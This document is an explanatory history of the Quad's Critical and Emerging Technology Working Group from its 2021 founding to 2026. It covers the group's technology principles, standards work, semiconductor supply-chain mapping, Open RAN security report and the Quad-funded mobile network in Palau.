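# The Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group: origins and work, 2021 to 2026

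## How the March 2021 summit created the working group

The Quad is a diplomatic grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States. It has no founding treaty and works through meetings and joint statements. Its leaders first met on 12 March 2021, by video, and agreed to set up the Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group, along with groups on vaccines and climate. The Quad uses "critical and emerging technology" to mean technologies that the four governments treat as strategically important, including telecoms, semiconductors, artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology. The working group was meant to help the four governments coordinate their policies on these technologies, chiefly on technical standards, telecoms equipment and supply chains.

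### From disaster relief to a leaders' summit

The four countries first worked as a group in the Tsunami Core Group, which coordinated their relief after the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004. *The Future of the Quad and the Emerging Architecture in the Indo-Pacific* (Mohan and Govella, 2022), a German Marshall Fund paper, traces the Quad to that effort. Little came of it until 2007, when Shinzo Abe, then prime minister of Japan, proposed a regular dialogue, and working-level officials met in Manila on the sidelines of the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security meeting of Southeast Asian states and their partners. China protested to all four governments. In 2008 Australia, under a new prime minister, Kevin Rudd, announced that it would not propose a second round, and the dialogue lapsed.

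The four countries revived the Quad in November 2017, again in Manila, mainly because of China's growing power. Joe Biden raised it to leaders' level less than two months after becoming US president, in a video meeting with Scott Morrison of Australia, Narendra Modi of India and Yoshihide Suga of Japan. At the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Jen Psaki, March 12, 2021* (2021), Jake Sullivan, the US national security adviser, told reporters that this was the first multilateral summit Biden had hosted in office, "and that's on purpose". Sullivan also denied that the Quad was a military alliance or "a new NATO". Working on economics, technology and climate let the four countries cooperate without looking like a military alliance.

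### Why technology joined the agenda

Telecoms equipment was a pressing worry. Mobile phones connect to a network through its radio access network (RAN), which consists of the antennas and radios on masts and the equipment that processes their signals. A few companies make most of this equipment, chiefly Huawei and ZTE of China, Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Samsung of South Korea. Operators have usually had to buy the radios and processing equipment for an area from the same company because the connections between them are proprietary. In an Open RAN design, these connections follow published specifications, so operators can combine parts from several suppliers and a new company can sell one part without making the rest.

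So none of the biggest makers came from a Quad country, and two were Chinese. The Federal Communications Commission, the US telecoms regulator, had designated Huawei and ZTE as national security threats in June 2020. The Indian magazine Swarajya gave this designation as background to the new group. On the day of the summit, a reporter told Sullivan that India was likely to stop its mobile carriers from using Huawei equipment. Sullivan called this a sovereign decision for India, but one consistent with what Washington had done and advocated.

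Influence over technical standards was a less visible concern. A technical standard is an agreed specification that lets products from different makers work together or meet a common level of quality or safety. Companies and other members of a standards body submit proposals, their engineers debate and revise the drafts in committees, and the members adopt a final text by consensus or vote. A company whose patented method is in that text can collect licence fees and gets a head start in making the products, so governments care a good deal about who attends the committees.

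Some American and allied analysts thought that China was using this process to its advantage. In *Common Code*, a 2020 plan from the Center for a New American Security in Washington, Martijn Rasser and colleagues argued that Beijing wanted Chinese technology to become the foundation of global platforms and that it tied its standards work to industrial policy. They wanted democracies to help their companies send full delegations to standards bodies and to press for reforms to prevent bloc voting. They also recommended Open RAN to restore competition in telecoms.

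By early 2021 there was also a shortage of computer chips. Kotasthane (2021), in *Siliconpolitik*, cited an estimate that the shortage would cost carmakers $60.6 billion in revenue that year. The pandemic had set it off, but Kotasthane blamed its severity on the structure of the industry. Manufacturing and testing are concentrated in East Asia, and a single company dominates the world market at several specialised steps, so one late shipment can disrupt the production plans of thousands of firms further down the supply chain. Taiwan alone accounted for 73 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in 2018. Governments can also deliberately cut off supply at these steps, as the United States had done when it stopped Huawei from getting chips made with American equipment.

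Rare earths, 17 metals used in electronics and military equipment, raised a similar problem. China produced 58 per cent of the world's supply in 2020 (Decena, 2021). The day before the summit, Decena also relayed a Nikkei Asia report that the four countries planned to develop rare-earth projects and technologies together. When a reporter asked about the chip shortage, Sullivan said the leaders had agreed that the technology group would look at supply chains, "whether it's semiconductors or rare earths".

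### Earlier plans for a technology alliance

Proposals for democracies to organise around technology predated the summit. In 2020 the British government called for a "Democracy 10" to deal with 5G and related issues, and former US officials had proposed a "Tech 10". The most detailed proposal was *Common Code*, which analysts at CNAS developed with Germany's Mercator Institute for China Studies and Japan's Asia Pacific Initiative. Axios' *How democracies can push back on China's growing tech dominance* (2020) previewed the plan that September. *Common Code* called for an informal body, without a treaty, that would decide by consensus. Leaders and ministers would meet yearly, with working groups below them. The agenda would include supply chains, export controls, investment funds and rules for surveillance technology.

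Critics of such schemes also usually objected to a wide agenda. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Should Democracies Confront China's Digital Rise* assessed an alliance of ten or twelve members and argued that its value would be doubtful unless governments confined it to a few core issues. A group meant to deny China advances in critical sectors would need to work on export controls and chip technology, while one meant to spread democratic norms would need a different design.

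The Quad's working group took up many of the same subjects as *Common Code* but had different members. *Common Code* listed Australia, Japan, the United States, Canada, South Korea, the European Union and five European countries as core members, and described India only as a "logical candidate" for later admission. The Quad included India from the start and had no European members.

A closer precursor was the Quad Tech Network, which Australia's Foreign Minister announced support for in *Australia strengthens global discussion on cyber and critical technology*. It linked the National Security College at the Australian National University with CNAS, the Observer Research Foundation in India and the National Graduate Institute for Policy Studies in Japan. Australia spent $500,000 on it, according to a press report cited in a Royal Australian Air Force note on proposals for the Quad. Those proposals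 included joint research on rare-earth processing and space, shared computing and data resources for AI, and innovation competitions. The four institutes were to publish their papers in late 2020 and early 2021, just before the summit.

The network was a "Track 2" exercise, meaning that researchers and other private people met and wrote without speaking for governments. Track 1 is official diplomacy. A Track 1.5 dialogue brings officials together with people from industry or research, usually under rules that forbid reporting who said what, so that officials can test ideas without committing their governments. The network held one in Canberra in September 2023, according to the ANU National Security College. The United States Studies Centre's *How the Quad can deliver in a new strategic era* describes another, which the centre hosted in Sydney in February 2026 with about three dozen participants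 from the four countries.

Pairs of Quad members had begun to cooperate as well. In January 2021, India and Japan signed a memorandum that covered 5G, telecoms security and undersea cables. *Evolving Idea of the Quad*, published by IDSA, a defence institute in New Delhi, mentions this agreement alongside India's cyber working group with Australia. Kotasthane traces the phrase "critical and emerging technologies" in the Quad group's name to a strategy that the Trump administration issued in October 2020, which listed 20 technologies important to US national security. The Biden administration kept the term, but the Quad did not publish its own list at the summit.

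### The two founding texts

The leaders issued a joint statement, "The Spirit of the Quad", and a longer fact sheet. The statement, published in full as *Quad Leaders' Joint Statement* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2021), has five paragraphs and mentions the working group in one clause of the last. It says the leaders will launch the group "to facilitate cooperation on international standards and innovative technologies of the future". The statement also lists critical technologies among the shared challenges the leaders would address, and has one sentence on keeping innovation consistent with a free and open Indo-Pacific.

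The fact sheet is the White House's *The Quad Vaccine Partnership*, which takes its title from the first and much the longest of its three parts. In the part on technology the leaders gave the group five tasks:

- to write a statement of principles on the design, development and use of technology;
- to help coordinate work on technology standards, both among the four national standards bodies and with a wider range of partners;
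- to encourage cooperation on telecoms deployment, on supplier diversification (widening the choice of equipment makers) and on future telecoms, in close contact with private companies;
- to help the four monitor trends and opportunities in critical and emerging technology, biotechnology included;
- to convene dialogues on critical technology supply chains.

The texts differ mostly in detail, though the statement's clause on the group covers telecoms and supply chains only if "innovative technologies" is read to include them. Only one of the five tasks, the statement of principles, required the group to produce a particular document, which the leaders published in September 2021. The other four were to "facilitate", "encourage" or "convene", which a group could do without producing anything except a record of meetings.

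Biotechnology is the only field outside telecoms that the fact sheet names. Neither text mentions AI, 5G, semiconductors or rare earths, and "China" appears only in the names of the East and South China Seas. The omissions are weak evidence of what the governments had in mind. Magnier reported in *Quad leaders will talk Covid-19 vaccines, 5G as well as China* that on the eve of the summit US officials had promised a common approach to 5G and other global standards. On the day of the summit, Sullivan described a group that would help set standards "in key technologies like 5G and artificial intelligence". The broad wording let each government read its own priorities into the mandate and postponed the choice among them.

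### A looser mandate than the vaccine effort

The founding documents treat the three groups very unequally. They describe a vaccine project but nothing comparable for the technology group. The US International Development Finance Corporation was to help finance Biological E, an Indian manufacturer, so that it could produce at least one billion vaccine doses by the end of 2022. Japan was discussing loans to India for the same purpose, and Australia took on much of the delivery in Southeast Asia.

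| | Vaccines | Climate | Critical and emerging technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | US finance for Biological E; US$77 million from Australia; US$41 million in Japanese grants, plus loans; at least US$100 million in US regional immunisation work | None stated | None stated |
| Target | At least one billion doses | A temperature limit in line with the Paris Agreement "within reach" | None |
| Deadline | End of 2022 for the doses; end of 2021 for further recommendations | None | None |
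| Named partner | Biological E | None | None |

The climate group was nearly as loosely defined, with four broad areas of cooperation and no budget. But it could measure its work against the Paris Agreement, an existing treaty with an agreed goal. The technology group had no equivalent, and the four countries had not yet settled which technologies they meant.

The leaders had promised to meet in person by the end of 2021, and Sullivan told reporters that the working groups would "deliver results" by then. In the same remarks, he also mentioned a group on cyber security, which appears in neither founding text. The leaders added cyber security, infrastructure and space to their agenda in September, according to CNAS (2022).

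It is unclear who ran the technology group, because neither the summit documents nor the rest of the public record names a chair or lead ministry. More is known about who was behind the idea. In *Allied Technology Cooperation*, a commentary for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Matthew Goodman and Dylan Gerstel pointed out that Japan had supported extending the Quad to emerging technology, and that several senior White House officials had worked on plans for technology cooperation before they joined the administration. Tarun Chhabra coordinated US technology partnerships with allies at the National Security Council from 2021 to 2025, according to the Aspen Security Forum biography *Tarun Chhabra*, which does not identify Chhabra as the group's chair. By contrast, Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published the names of the officials who led the four delegations to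 the Tokyo meeting of the Quad's separate cyber group.

### Reception in spring 2021

Goodman and Gerstel called the working group "the first concrete step toward a 'tech alliance'". But they thought it much narrower than other EU and US proposals at the time, such as the Trade and Technology Council that the European Commission had suggested in December 2020. The action items were mostly dialogues, and Goodman and Gerstel expected the leaders to put vaccines first in the short term. Their wider doubts about technology alliances also applied to the Quad. Allies disagreed about the threat from China and were using public money to compete with one another in batteries, AI and chips.

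Kotasthane, writing in April for the Institute of South Asian Studies in Singapore, found the details of the technology group "the least forthcoming" of the three. The four countries had not said which technologies counted as critical, which suggested to Kotasthane that they still had much to agree on, and they had not decided how they would work together. Kotasthane proposed starting with chips. American companies led in chip design and Japanese companies in the materials for making chips, so the members' strengths were complementary, and Kotasthane expected a success there to build confidence for the harder talks on standards and principles. Kotasthane also argued that no country could make everything at home. Intel manufactured most of the chips it designed but still relied on 16,000 suppliers around the world.

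This criticism of the mandate was sensible, although a chip partnership would have needed money, and the leaders had offered none. Trisha Ray, an analyst at the Observer Research Foundation, objected that the Quad wanted "trusted" technology but had yet to explain what the word meant beyond measures aimed at China.

China's government reacted to the Quad as a whole and did not single out the technology group. Its foreign minister, Wang Yi, had compared the Quad to sea foam in 2018. By March 2021 the tone was more anxious, according to a commentary listed in RSIS's *Beijing Has Concerns About Quad Despite Publicly Dismissing It* (2021). Hours before the summit, a foreign ministry spokesman warned countries against forming exclusive blocs. Three days later, spokesman Zhao Lijian told "certain countries" to drop their Cold War mentality and attacked "enclosed small cliques", according to China's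 Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on March 15, 2021* (2021). The Hindu's *Quad summit* (2021) described this as China's strongest statement on the Quad up to then. At the same press conference, Zhao rejected a new US finding against Huawei and ZTE and accused Washington of suppressing Chinese companies to keep a US monopoly in technology.

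Chinese commentators paid more attention to the economics. Industry experts in Global Times' *Quad may pose some challenge to China-produced rare earths* (2021) agreed that the four countries had reason to cooperate on rare earths, but expected them to depend on China for years because they lacked refining skills and faced higher costs. Xin Qiang, a Chinese scholar, wrote in May that economics and technology mattered more than military affairs in the US-China rivalry, and that the United States wanted its partners' help against China in chips, 5G and AI. But *Expanding Quad to economic sphere easier said than done* (Xin, 2021) doubted that they would help much. Japan and Australia had just joined a regional trade agreement with China, US limits on exports of vaccine materials had deepened Indian distrust, and American coal exporters had gained from Australia's losses in the Chinese market.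 Xin expected the other three to support Washington verbally and use the Quad for their own needs.

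## What the group delivered by the Washington summit of September 2021

The four leaders met in person for the first time at the White House on 24 September 2021. They published a set of technology principles, the only document they had asked the working group for in March. They also announced two contact groups on standards, a study of semiconductor supply chains, an industry dialogue on Open RAN and a scan of trends in biotechnology, though most of this work had barely begun.

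### The months before the summit

The four governments do not seem to have published the dates of the group's meetings between March and September, the names of those who attended or any minutes. *Quad* (2026), from India's Ministry of External Affairs, lists key documents for each year. Its entries for 2021 cover meetings of leaders, foreign ministers and senior officials but include no readout from the working group. The list is selective, so the ministry may have left out something the group issued.

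Senior officials from the four foreign ministries discussed technology by video on 12 August, six weeks before the summit. *Quad Senior Officials' Meeting, 12 August 2021* (DFAT, 2021), the Australian foreign ministry's account, says they "noted progress" on the leaders' technology commitments. India's account, posted by the High Commission of India in Fiji, says they "explored possibilities of collaboration" on technology. India's wording sounds like an earlier stage of work, though diplomats choose such phrases cautiously and the difference may mean nothing. The Australian account names no product of the group's work.

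### From five tasks to four efforts

In its fact sheet for the September summit, the White House reported that the group had divided its work into four efforts: technical standards, the rollout of 5G with a wider choice of suppliers, horizon-scanning, and technology supply chains. Horizon-scanning means watching technical trends systematically to spot risks and chances for cooperation early. These efforts correspond to four of the five March tasks, and the group had now finished the fifth, the statement of principles. *Quad Working Groups*, from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, still listed the same four lines of work after the 2023 summit.

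| March task | September output | State on 24 September 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Write a statement of principles | Quad Principles on Technology Design, Development, Governance, and Use | Finished text |
| Help coordinate work on standards | Contact groups on advanced communications and on artificial intelligence | Bodies announced |
| Encourage cooperation on telecoms and supplier diversification | Open RAN industry dialogue; joint work on testing | Dialogue set up; testing work only begun |
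| Monitor trends, biotechnology included | Scan of advanced biotechnologies | Work only begun |
| Convene dialogues on supply chains | Semiconductor supply chain initiative | Work only begun |

The supply-chain task changed the most. In March the leaders had asked only for dialogues, but in September they promised a joint study of one industry. They also named semiconductors and AI, which neither founding text had mentioned. This partly answered the complaint that the four countries had not said which technologies they meant. In October the Synergia Foundation, an Indian think tank, wrote in its commentary *A Flag-bearer in Tech?* (2021) that uncertainty about the Quad's technological goals had "somewhat dissipated". The leaders still published no list of critical technologies and committed no money to any of the group's work.

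### The technology principles

The Quad leaders issued the principles as a separate joint statement of about two pages (Biden, Morrison and colleagues, 2021). The statement has 17 points under three headings and names no country or particular technology.

The first heading is "Support universal values". The leaders committed to technology that benefits society and respects freedom of expression and privacy. They supported the "autonomy, agency, and dignity of individuals" and opposed unfair discrimination in how people design and use technology. They also wrote that technology should not serve "malicious activities such as authoritarian surveillance and oppression", terrorism or disinformation. All four governments run surveillance programmes of their own, and because the leaders did not define "authoritarian", each government can decide that the word does not cover its own programmes.

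Under the second heading, on trust and resilience, the leaders expected suppliers to make and maintain secure systems and to be "trustworthy, transparent, and accountable". They said developers should follow "security-by-design", which means building security into a product instead of patching it afterwards. They wrote that illicit transfer or theft of technology "should be addressed", but did not say by whom or how. The leaders called resilient, diverse and secure supply chains for hardware, software and services vital to their shared national interests, and favoured close cooperation on them with "allies and partners who share our values".

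The third heading, on competition and research, has nine points. The leaders backed open markets but accepted subsidies if governments award them transparently. They endorsed industry-led, consensus-based standards. They also committed to reduce barriers to sharing research data, to exchange researchers and to pursue joint research projects "where possible". They ended by inviting all nations to join them.

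The Register's *'Quad' group seeks to set security standards for global tech industry* (2021) presents the passage on suppliers as part of a plan for new global security standards. That is an overstatement, because the passage expresses only a general expectation of secure systems and lacks the requirements a technical standard would give engineers to test a product against.

Other readers focused on China. The Hindu wrote that China loomed over the outcomes although no Quad statement named it, and the Synergia Foundation read the line on authoritarian surveillance as a criticism of Beijing. Australia, Britain and the United States had just announced AUKUS, a pact to supply Australia with nuclear-powered submarines, and the timing encouraged such readings. The Synergia Foundation thought that, with AUKUS in place, the Quad was recasting itself as a counterweight to China in non-military fields,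 especially technology. US officials denied any connection, and one called the two "completely separate initiatives" in the White House's *Background Press Call by Senior Administration Officials Previewing the Quad Leaders Summit* (2021).

### Contact groups on standards

The leaders promised two contact groups, one on advanced communications (5G and later networks) and one on artificial intelligence. Each would work on "standards-development activities" and "foundational pre-standardization research". Pre-standardization research produces what engineers need before they can draft a standard, such as agreed definitions and reliable ways to measure performance. For example, two laboratories cannot compare the accuracy or safety of AI systems until they agree on what to measure and how. Government laboratories do much of this work, and it is easier to share than a negotiating position because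 no company's patent is yet at stake.

Only standards bodies can adopt standards, but the four governments could use a contact group to compare positions before a meeting and agree on which proposals to support. The summit's main communiqué, *Joint Statement by President Biden, Prime Minister Scott Morrison of Australia* (Biden, Morrison and colleagues, 2021), said the governments would also coordinate in organisations such as the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for telecoms.

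The leaders wanted the contact groups to promote a "private-sector-led" approach, which is in some tension with coordinating at the ITU. Companies take part in the ITU's standards work, but it is an intergovernmental body, so coordination there is partly a job for diplomats. The two aims are compatible if governments coordinate mainly to keep decisions with industry, but the leaders did not say this explicitly. They also gave no starting date for either group and named no chairs.

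### The semiconductor initiative

The semiconductor initiative was to map capacity, identify vulnerabilities and "bolster supply-chain security" for chips and their vital components. Mapping capacity means finding out which companies and countries design chips, supply the chemicals and machines, make the chips, and test and package them. A vulnerability is a point in the supply chain that depends on one supplier or one place. The leaders gave no details about the last step, which is the expensive one because governments usually have to pay for a second source or for stockpiles.

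It is unclear whether the mapping had started, because the fact sheet says the leaders "will launch" the initiative, while the communiqué says they "are mapping" the supply chains of critical technologies and materials, including semiconductors. The communiqué's wording is also broader and could cover the rare earths that Sullivan had mentioned in March. Neither text includes a deadline or a commitment to publish the results. A US official who briefed reporters the evening before described the aim modestly, as supporting "at least a somewhat diverse and competitive market".

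Breaking Defense, an American trade publication, described the chip and 5G efforts as ways to loosen China's hold on those technologies. This description fits 5G better than chips. China had two of the largest makers of network equipment, but Taiwan dominated contract chipmaking, and the chip industry depended on Taiwan and on several companies in Quad countries at least as clearly as it did on China. Australia had a different interest. InnovationAus' *Quad commitment on semiconductor supply chain, tech principles* connected the initiative with calls for the country to do more in technology supply chains than mine raw materials, at a time when most refining and production took place in Asia.

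### The Open RAN industry dialogue

The telecoms work had advanced furthest. The four governments had already launched a Track 1.5 dialogue on deploying and adopting Open RAN, coordinated by the Open RAN Policy Coalition, an industry group that lobbies governments to support the technology. The coalition's role gave officials quick access to the companies that build and buy the equipment, but it also meant that an advocate of Open RAN was organising the discussion of its merits.

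The dialogue probably began with the Quad Open RAN Forum, a two-and-a-half-hour online event on 28 July, though the fact sheet does not mention the forum by name. Radisys (2021), a telecoms supplier, advertised it as bringing government and industry leaders together "for the first time". The planned topics were existing deployments, network security and the technology's effect on competition. BSA, a software trade association, made the industry's case for public support in its notice, *The Quad Open RAN Forum* (2021). It said that operators had deployed Open RAN in 35 countries, including all four Quad members, and that governments now had a "critical role" in helping it spread. The figure counts pilots as well as commercial networks, so it shows wide interest but not how well the technology works at scale. The forum became a series, and Mavenir's *Fourth Quad Open RAN Forum* lists the financing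 of large deployments among the later topics.

The leaders also promised joint work on testing and test facilities. Testing is a practical obstacle for Open RAN. When one company supplies the whole radio network, it checks that the parts work together and is responsible for any fault. An operator that combines radios from one company with software from another has to do this itself or pay someone else to do it, and each connection between suppliers' products is another place where security can fail. The leaders undertook in the communiqué to demonstrate "the scalability and cybersecurity of open, standards-based technology" in 2022, which was the only commitment in the technology programme with a date.

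### The biotechnology scan

The group would start its horizon-scanning with synthetic biology, genome sequencing and biomanufacturing. The four governments would monitor trends in these fields and look for "related opportunities for cooperation". Synthetic biology is the design of organisms or genetic parts with new functions. Genome sequencing reads the order of the chemical units in DNA. Biomanufacturing uses living cells to make products such as medicines and industrial chemicals.

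The leaders did not explain why biotechnology came first, but it was the only field they had singled out for monitoring in March, and the pandemic had made the subject urgent. They also mentioned sequencing in the health part of the fact sheet, where they promised better surveillance of viral genomes. They did not say how the two programmes would relate to each other, who would carry out the scan or whether anyone outside government would see it.

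At the same summit, the leaders set up separate groups for cyber security, space and the Quad Fellowship. The fellowship was a privately funded scheme to send 100 science and engineering students a year to American universities, and Schmidt Futures, a philanthropic organisation, would run it.

### Did the principles change anything?

The principles require no new law or spending, and the leaders set up no reporting or review, so a government could sign them without changing its policies. It could cite the point on state incentives when subsidising chip factories, or the points on trustworthy vendors when excluding a Chinese supplier. But governments did not need the principles to exclude suppliers. The Hindu noted that India had left Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G trials in May 2021, four months before the summit.

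The four countries disagreed most clearly over data rules. At the G20 in 2019, India had declined to join the Osaka Track, an effort to set common rules for moving data across borders. India's data localisation rules also required companies to keep certain data inside the country, and the Synergia Foundation described disputes over them with Google, Amazon, Mastercard and Visa. The foundation warned that the principles might remain a "paper tiger" until the Quad agreed on how companies may store and transfer data.

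The principles do not address this dispute. Their only commitment on data concerns research projects, so India's localisation rules did not conflict with anything India had signed. Leaving out commercial data probably made agreement easier, but it also meant that a document about technology governance did not cover a large part of digital trade.

The conflict over telecoms standards related more closely to the text of the principles. India had developed 5Gi, its own variant of the 5G standard, and the ITU had approved it. Major equipment makers objected that it would require significant changes to hardware, and some feared that it would isolate India's 5G market from the rest of the world. The Observer Research Foundation's *A Matter of Trust* also cites 5Gi when discussing how India's position can diverge from the Quad's. A critic could argue that 5Gi was at odds with the leaders' support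 for interoperability, and India could answer that an international body had approved the standard, but the principles provide no way to settle the argument.

Defenders of the Quad's informal methods mostly spoke about the grouping as a whole. The US official who previewed the summit called it an "unofficial gathering" meant to build better communication and "habits of cooperation". Marise Payne, then Australia's foreign minister, called it a diplomatic network that "engages flexibly and practically", as Mohan and Govella quote her. India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, made a similar case that December. He thought the Quad had moved "very effectively and well" over the past year and praised its choice of practical subjects, according to Republic World's *Jaishankar says QUAD 'very open-minded'; stresses need to bolster India's supply chain* (2021).

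The four governments agreed on the principles within six months, which they could hardly have done with a treaty that had to settle the dispute over data. Officials could then build on the agreed wording. In 2023, the *Quad Principles on Critical and Emerging Technology Standards*, published by Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, opened by repeating the 2021 commitment to industry-led, consensus-based work. This supports the claim that a non-binding text can make the next one easier to write. It is much weaker evidence that any of the four governments changed a policy. The United States Studies Centre's *Why the Quad has a big role in the new techno-diplomacy* identified the key issue as how to turn such shared foundations into "a strong practical agenda".

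## How the lines of work developed from the 2022 to the 2024 summits

The Quad's leaders met in Tokyo on 24 May 2022, in Hiroshima on 20 May 2023 and in Wilmington, Delaware, on 21 September 2024. In Tokyo and Hiroshima, they mostly agreed to further technology principles and memorandums. By the Wilmington summit, they had also committed money to a few projects. The largest was a new mobile network for Palau, a Pacific island country with fewer than 20,000 people.

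The table below draws on the official summaries of the three summits: the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2022) for Tokyo, the White House's *Quad Leaders’ Summit Fact Sheet* (2023) for Hiroshima, and narendramodi.in's *Fact Sheet* (2024) for Wilmington, a copy of the joint text on the Indian prime minister's website. Later results come mainly from the Australian Foreign Minister's *Factsheet* (2026) on the May 2026 foreign ministers' meeting in New Delhi.

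| Line of work | Texts agreed | Money committed | Built or in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standards | Standards principles (2023) | None stated | An information-sharing network; two Track 1.5 dialogues |
| Telecoms | Open RAN memorandum (2022); security report (2023) | About $20 million for Palau; $8 million from the US and Japan for trials and training in the Philippines | Palau network under construction |
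| Supply chains | Supply-chain principles (2022); semiconductor memorandum (2024) | None stated for semiconductors | A map of semiconductor supply chains, apparently unpublished |
| Horizon-scanning and research | Memorandum between science agencies (2024) | Over $6 million for farming research; $2 million for biotechnology | Six farming research projects; a private investors' network |

### Standards

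Countries have more influence in a standards body if they know early what other members plan to propose. In Tokyo the leaders announced an International Standards Cooperation Network, through which governments would share such information. For example, an Australian official who heard of a new proposal on 5G security could alert the other three governments in time for their engineers to study it. The leaders intended the network for "like-minded allies and partners", so it could have included countries outside the Quad.

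The network was slow to start. *Critical and emerging technology*, the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's summary of the work up to the Hiroshima summit, still described the Quad as "launching" it. By then the White House was presenting the network as a channel between Quad members and did not mention other countries. Across the three summit summaries, the governments named no standard that they had written or changed through the network.

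In Hiroshima the leaders also published their principles on technology standards, which support an "industry-led, consensus-based" approach. A footnote in the text from Australia's Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet defines "industry" to include universities, non-governmental organisations, civil society and standards bodies as well as companies. "Consensus-based" means that the people who draft a standard try to reach agreement among everyone it affects, including governments, industry and citizens, so governments take part in the process but do not control it. The White House's summary instead used "private sector-led", which is narrower than the footnote's definition of industry.

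The principles are voluntary but more specific than the 2021 text. The leaders opposed using standards to force companies to hand over technology. They also asked standards bodies to coordinate so that their work does not diverge or overlap. This is relevant to disputes such as the one over India's 5Gi, although the principles still provide no way to settle them. The leaders supported diverse and inclusive data sets for AI and wanted standards to help manage unwanted bias in critical technologies generally.

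By September 2024 the group's standards sub-group had launched two Track 1.5 dialogues on AI and advanced communications, the same fields for which the leaders had promised contact groups in 2021. One topic was conformity assessment for AI, which means checking by tests, inspection or certification that a system meets a standard. If the four countries accepted one another's checks, a company would not have to repeat them in each market. The leaders reported that these discussions had started but did not report any agreed test or joint proposal. In May 2026 the foreign ministers announced another standards project, mainly on 6G.

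### Open RAN and its security

On the day of the Tokyo summit, the four governments signed a memorandum on 5G supplier diversification and Open RAN. The Observer Research Foundation cites the 2020 border clash between India and China in the Galwan Valley, and doubts about whether equipment makers could be trusted, as background to such cooperation. According to *Signing Memorandum of Cooperation on 5G Supplier Diversification and Open RAN* (2022), from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, the signatories would share information on testing, interoperability and security, and consider "the possibility of sharing a test environment". The White House's promise of "testbed activity" sounds firmer. The Australian summary from the following year lists an online workshop for experts who run national test facilities, but no shared laboratory.

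The memorandum led to a long technical study, the Quad Critical and Emerging Technology Working Group's *Open RAN Security Report* (2023). Japan initiated the study, according to its Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications' *Publication of Japan-U.S.-Australia-India Open RAN Security Report* (2023). Government bodies in several countries had warned that Open RAN could make networks less secure, and the Quad wanted an objective comparison with traditional equipment.

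The analysts listed possible attacks on each part of an Open RAN network and rated the risks. They used STRIDE, a method that sorts threats into six types, such as tampering and denial of service. They rated risks as high in ten components and interfaces. The cloud platform that runs the network's software had the most threats. But only 4 per cent of the threats were unique to Open RAN, and the analysts concluded that operators could make it as secure as a traditional network if they took the right precautions.

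The 4 per cent of threats counted as unique to Open RAN excludes those from cloud platforms, because traditional networks can use such platforms too. An operator whose present network does not use one would still face those threats for the first time if it switched, so the figure understates the new threats to that operator. It also gives a minor threat the same weight as a serious one.

The laboratory evidence was also narrow. The team tested the open fronthaul, the connection between the radio on a mast and the equipment that processes its signals, and found that operators could address the risks by following the published specification. It then inferred that the same approach would reduce the risks at other connections. The inference is plausible because the technology is similar, but it is weaker evidence than testing each connection.

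Official and outside readers emphasised different findings. The White House highlighted "important cybersecurity advantages", while an agency report in the Indian newspaper Business Standard (2023) quoted the warning that operators would have to take on new security responsibilities. The Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet gave a more balanced summary than the White House in its *Open RAN Security Report*. The department acknowledged that Open RAN slightly increases the number of places an attacker can target, and that engineers were still writing the security specifications.

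*Open RAN* (2023), a discussion paper from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy institute, raised similar concerns about complexity and limited experience with the technology, and called for investment in training. The United States and Japan pledged $8 million for field trials and the Asia Open RAN Academy in the Philippines, and in Wilmington the United States announced plans for over $7 million more, partly for training in South Asia. The leaders also said they would explore helping Tuvalu prepare for 5G.

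### Palau's new network

The Quad's main attempt to put Open RAN into practice was in Palau. In Hiroshima the leaders promised to help the Palau National Communications Corporation (PNCC), the state-owned operator, build the first such network in the Pacific islands. PNCC had last upgraded its mobile network in 2017, and the network was over capacity in the most crowded areas. The 2023 plan from the US Trade and Development Agency (USTDA) had three phases. PNCC would first replace the core network, which manages calls and data, and test a few Open RAN sites. It would then replace the equipment at its 54 existing sites and finally add about 61 new ones.

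USTDA's *Palau Selects Trusted U.S. Digital Technology Providers* describes the project as a way to secure the network against "high-risk technology providers" and as a model for other islands. USTDA did not name these providers, but the phrase fits earlier US measures against Huawei and ZTE.

Work went slowly. On 21 June 2023 USTDA signed a grant agreement with PNCC in Koror, with representatives of all four Quad governments present. The $870,000 grant paid for planning, and an American consultancy, Widelity, helped PNCC design the network and evaluate bids. USTDA's *Palau PNCC Network Modernization RFP* set a deadline of 14 August 2024 for companies' proposals. PNCC announced its choice 18 months later, in February 2026. Neither PNCC nor USTDA explained in its announcement why the selection took so long. PNCC expects the whole network to be working by the end of March 2027, almost four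 years after the Hiroshima summit.

By September 2024 the Quad had committed about $20 million. PNCC (2026) lists the funders as the US Treasury, the US Department of the Interior and Australia's Department of Home Affairs. It describes the Quad countries as sponsors but lists no Indian or Japanese funder.

The choice of suppliers was surprising for a project meant to show the benefits of Open RAN. Island Times' *PNCC begins preparation for new 5G mobile network*, a 2024 report on staff training, had explained Open RAN as a way to use equipment "from a variety of vendors". Nokia, one of the few big makers that already dominated the market, is supplying both the core network and the entire radio network. USTDA did not mention Nokia but named three American companies: Dell, which provides servers and storage; LotusFlare, which provides a platform for customer services; and Groundhog Technologies,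 which provides software that analyses the network's performance.

PNCC calls its design a "pragmatic approach to Open RAN principles". It invited bids for separate parts of the network and says this avoided dependence on one supplier. USTDA nonetheless counts the project as the first commercial use of Open RAN equipment in the Pacific islands. Both descriptions may be fair, because an operator can buy a whole radio network with open connections from one company and add equipment from others later. But PNCC did not specify in its announcement which connections are open. The project met the aim of using a supplier that the Quad governments trust, but it has not yet shown that a small operator can combine radio equipment from several companies.

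Other operators have made similar choices. The *Open Network Index* (2026), by the consultancy Analysys Mason, found that 24 per cent of operators surveyed had adopted Open RAN from a single supplier, up from 16 per cent a year earlier. The share that had adopted it from several suppliers was unchanged at 8 per cent. The study also found that operators had scaled back their plans for networks that mix suppliers and that fewer companies were challenging the established makers.

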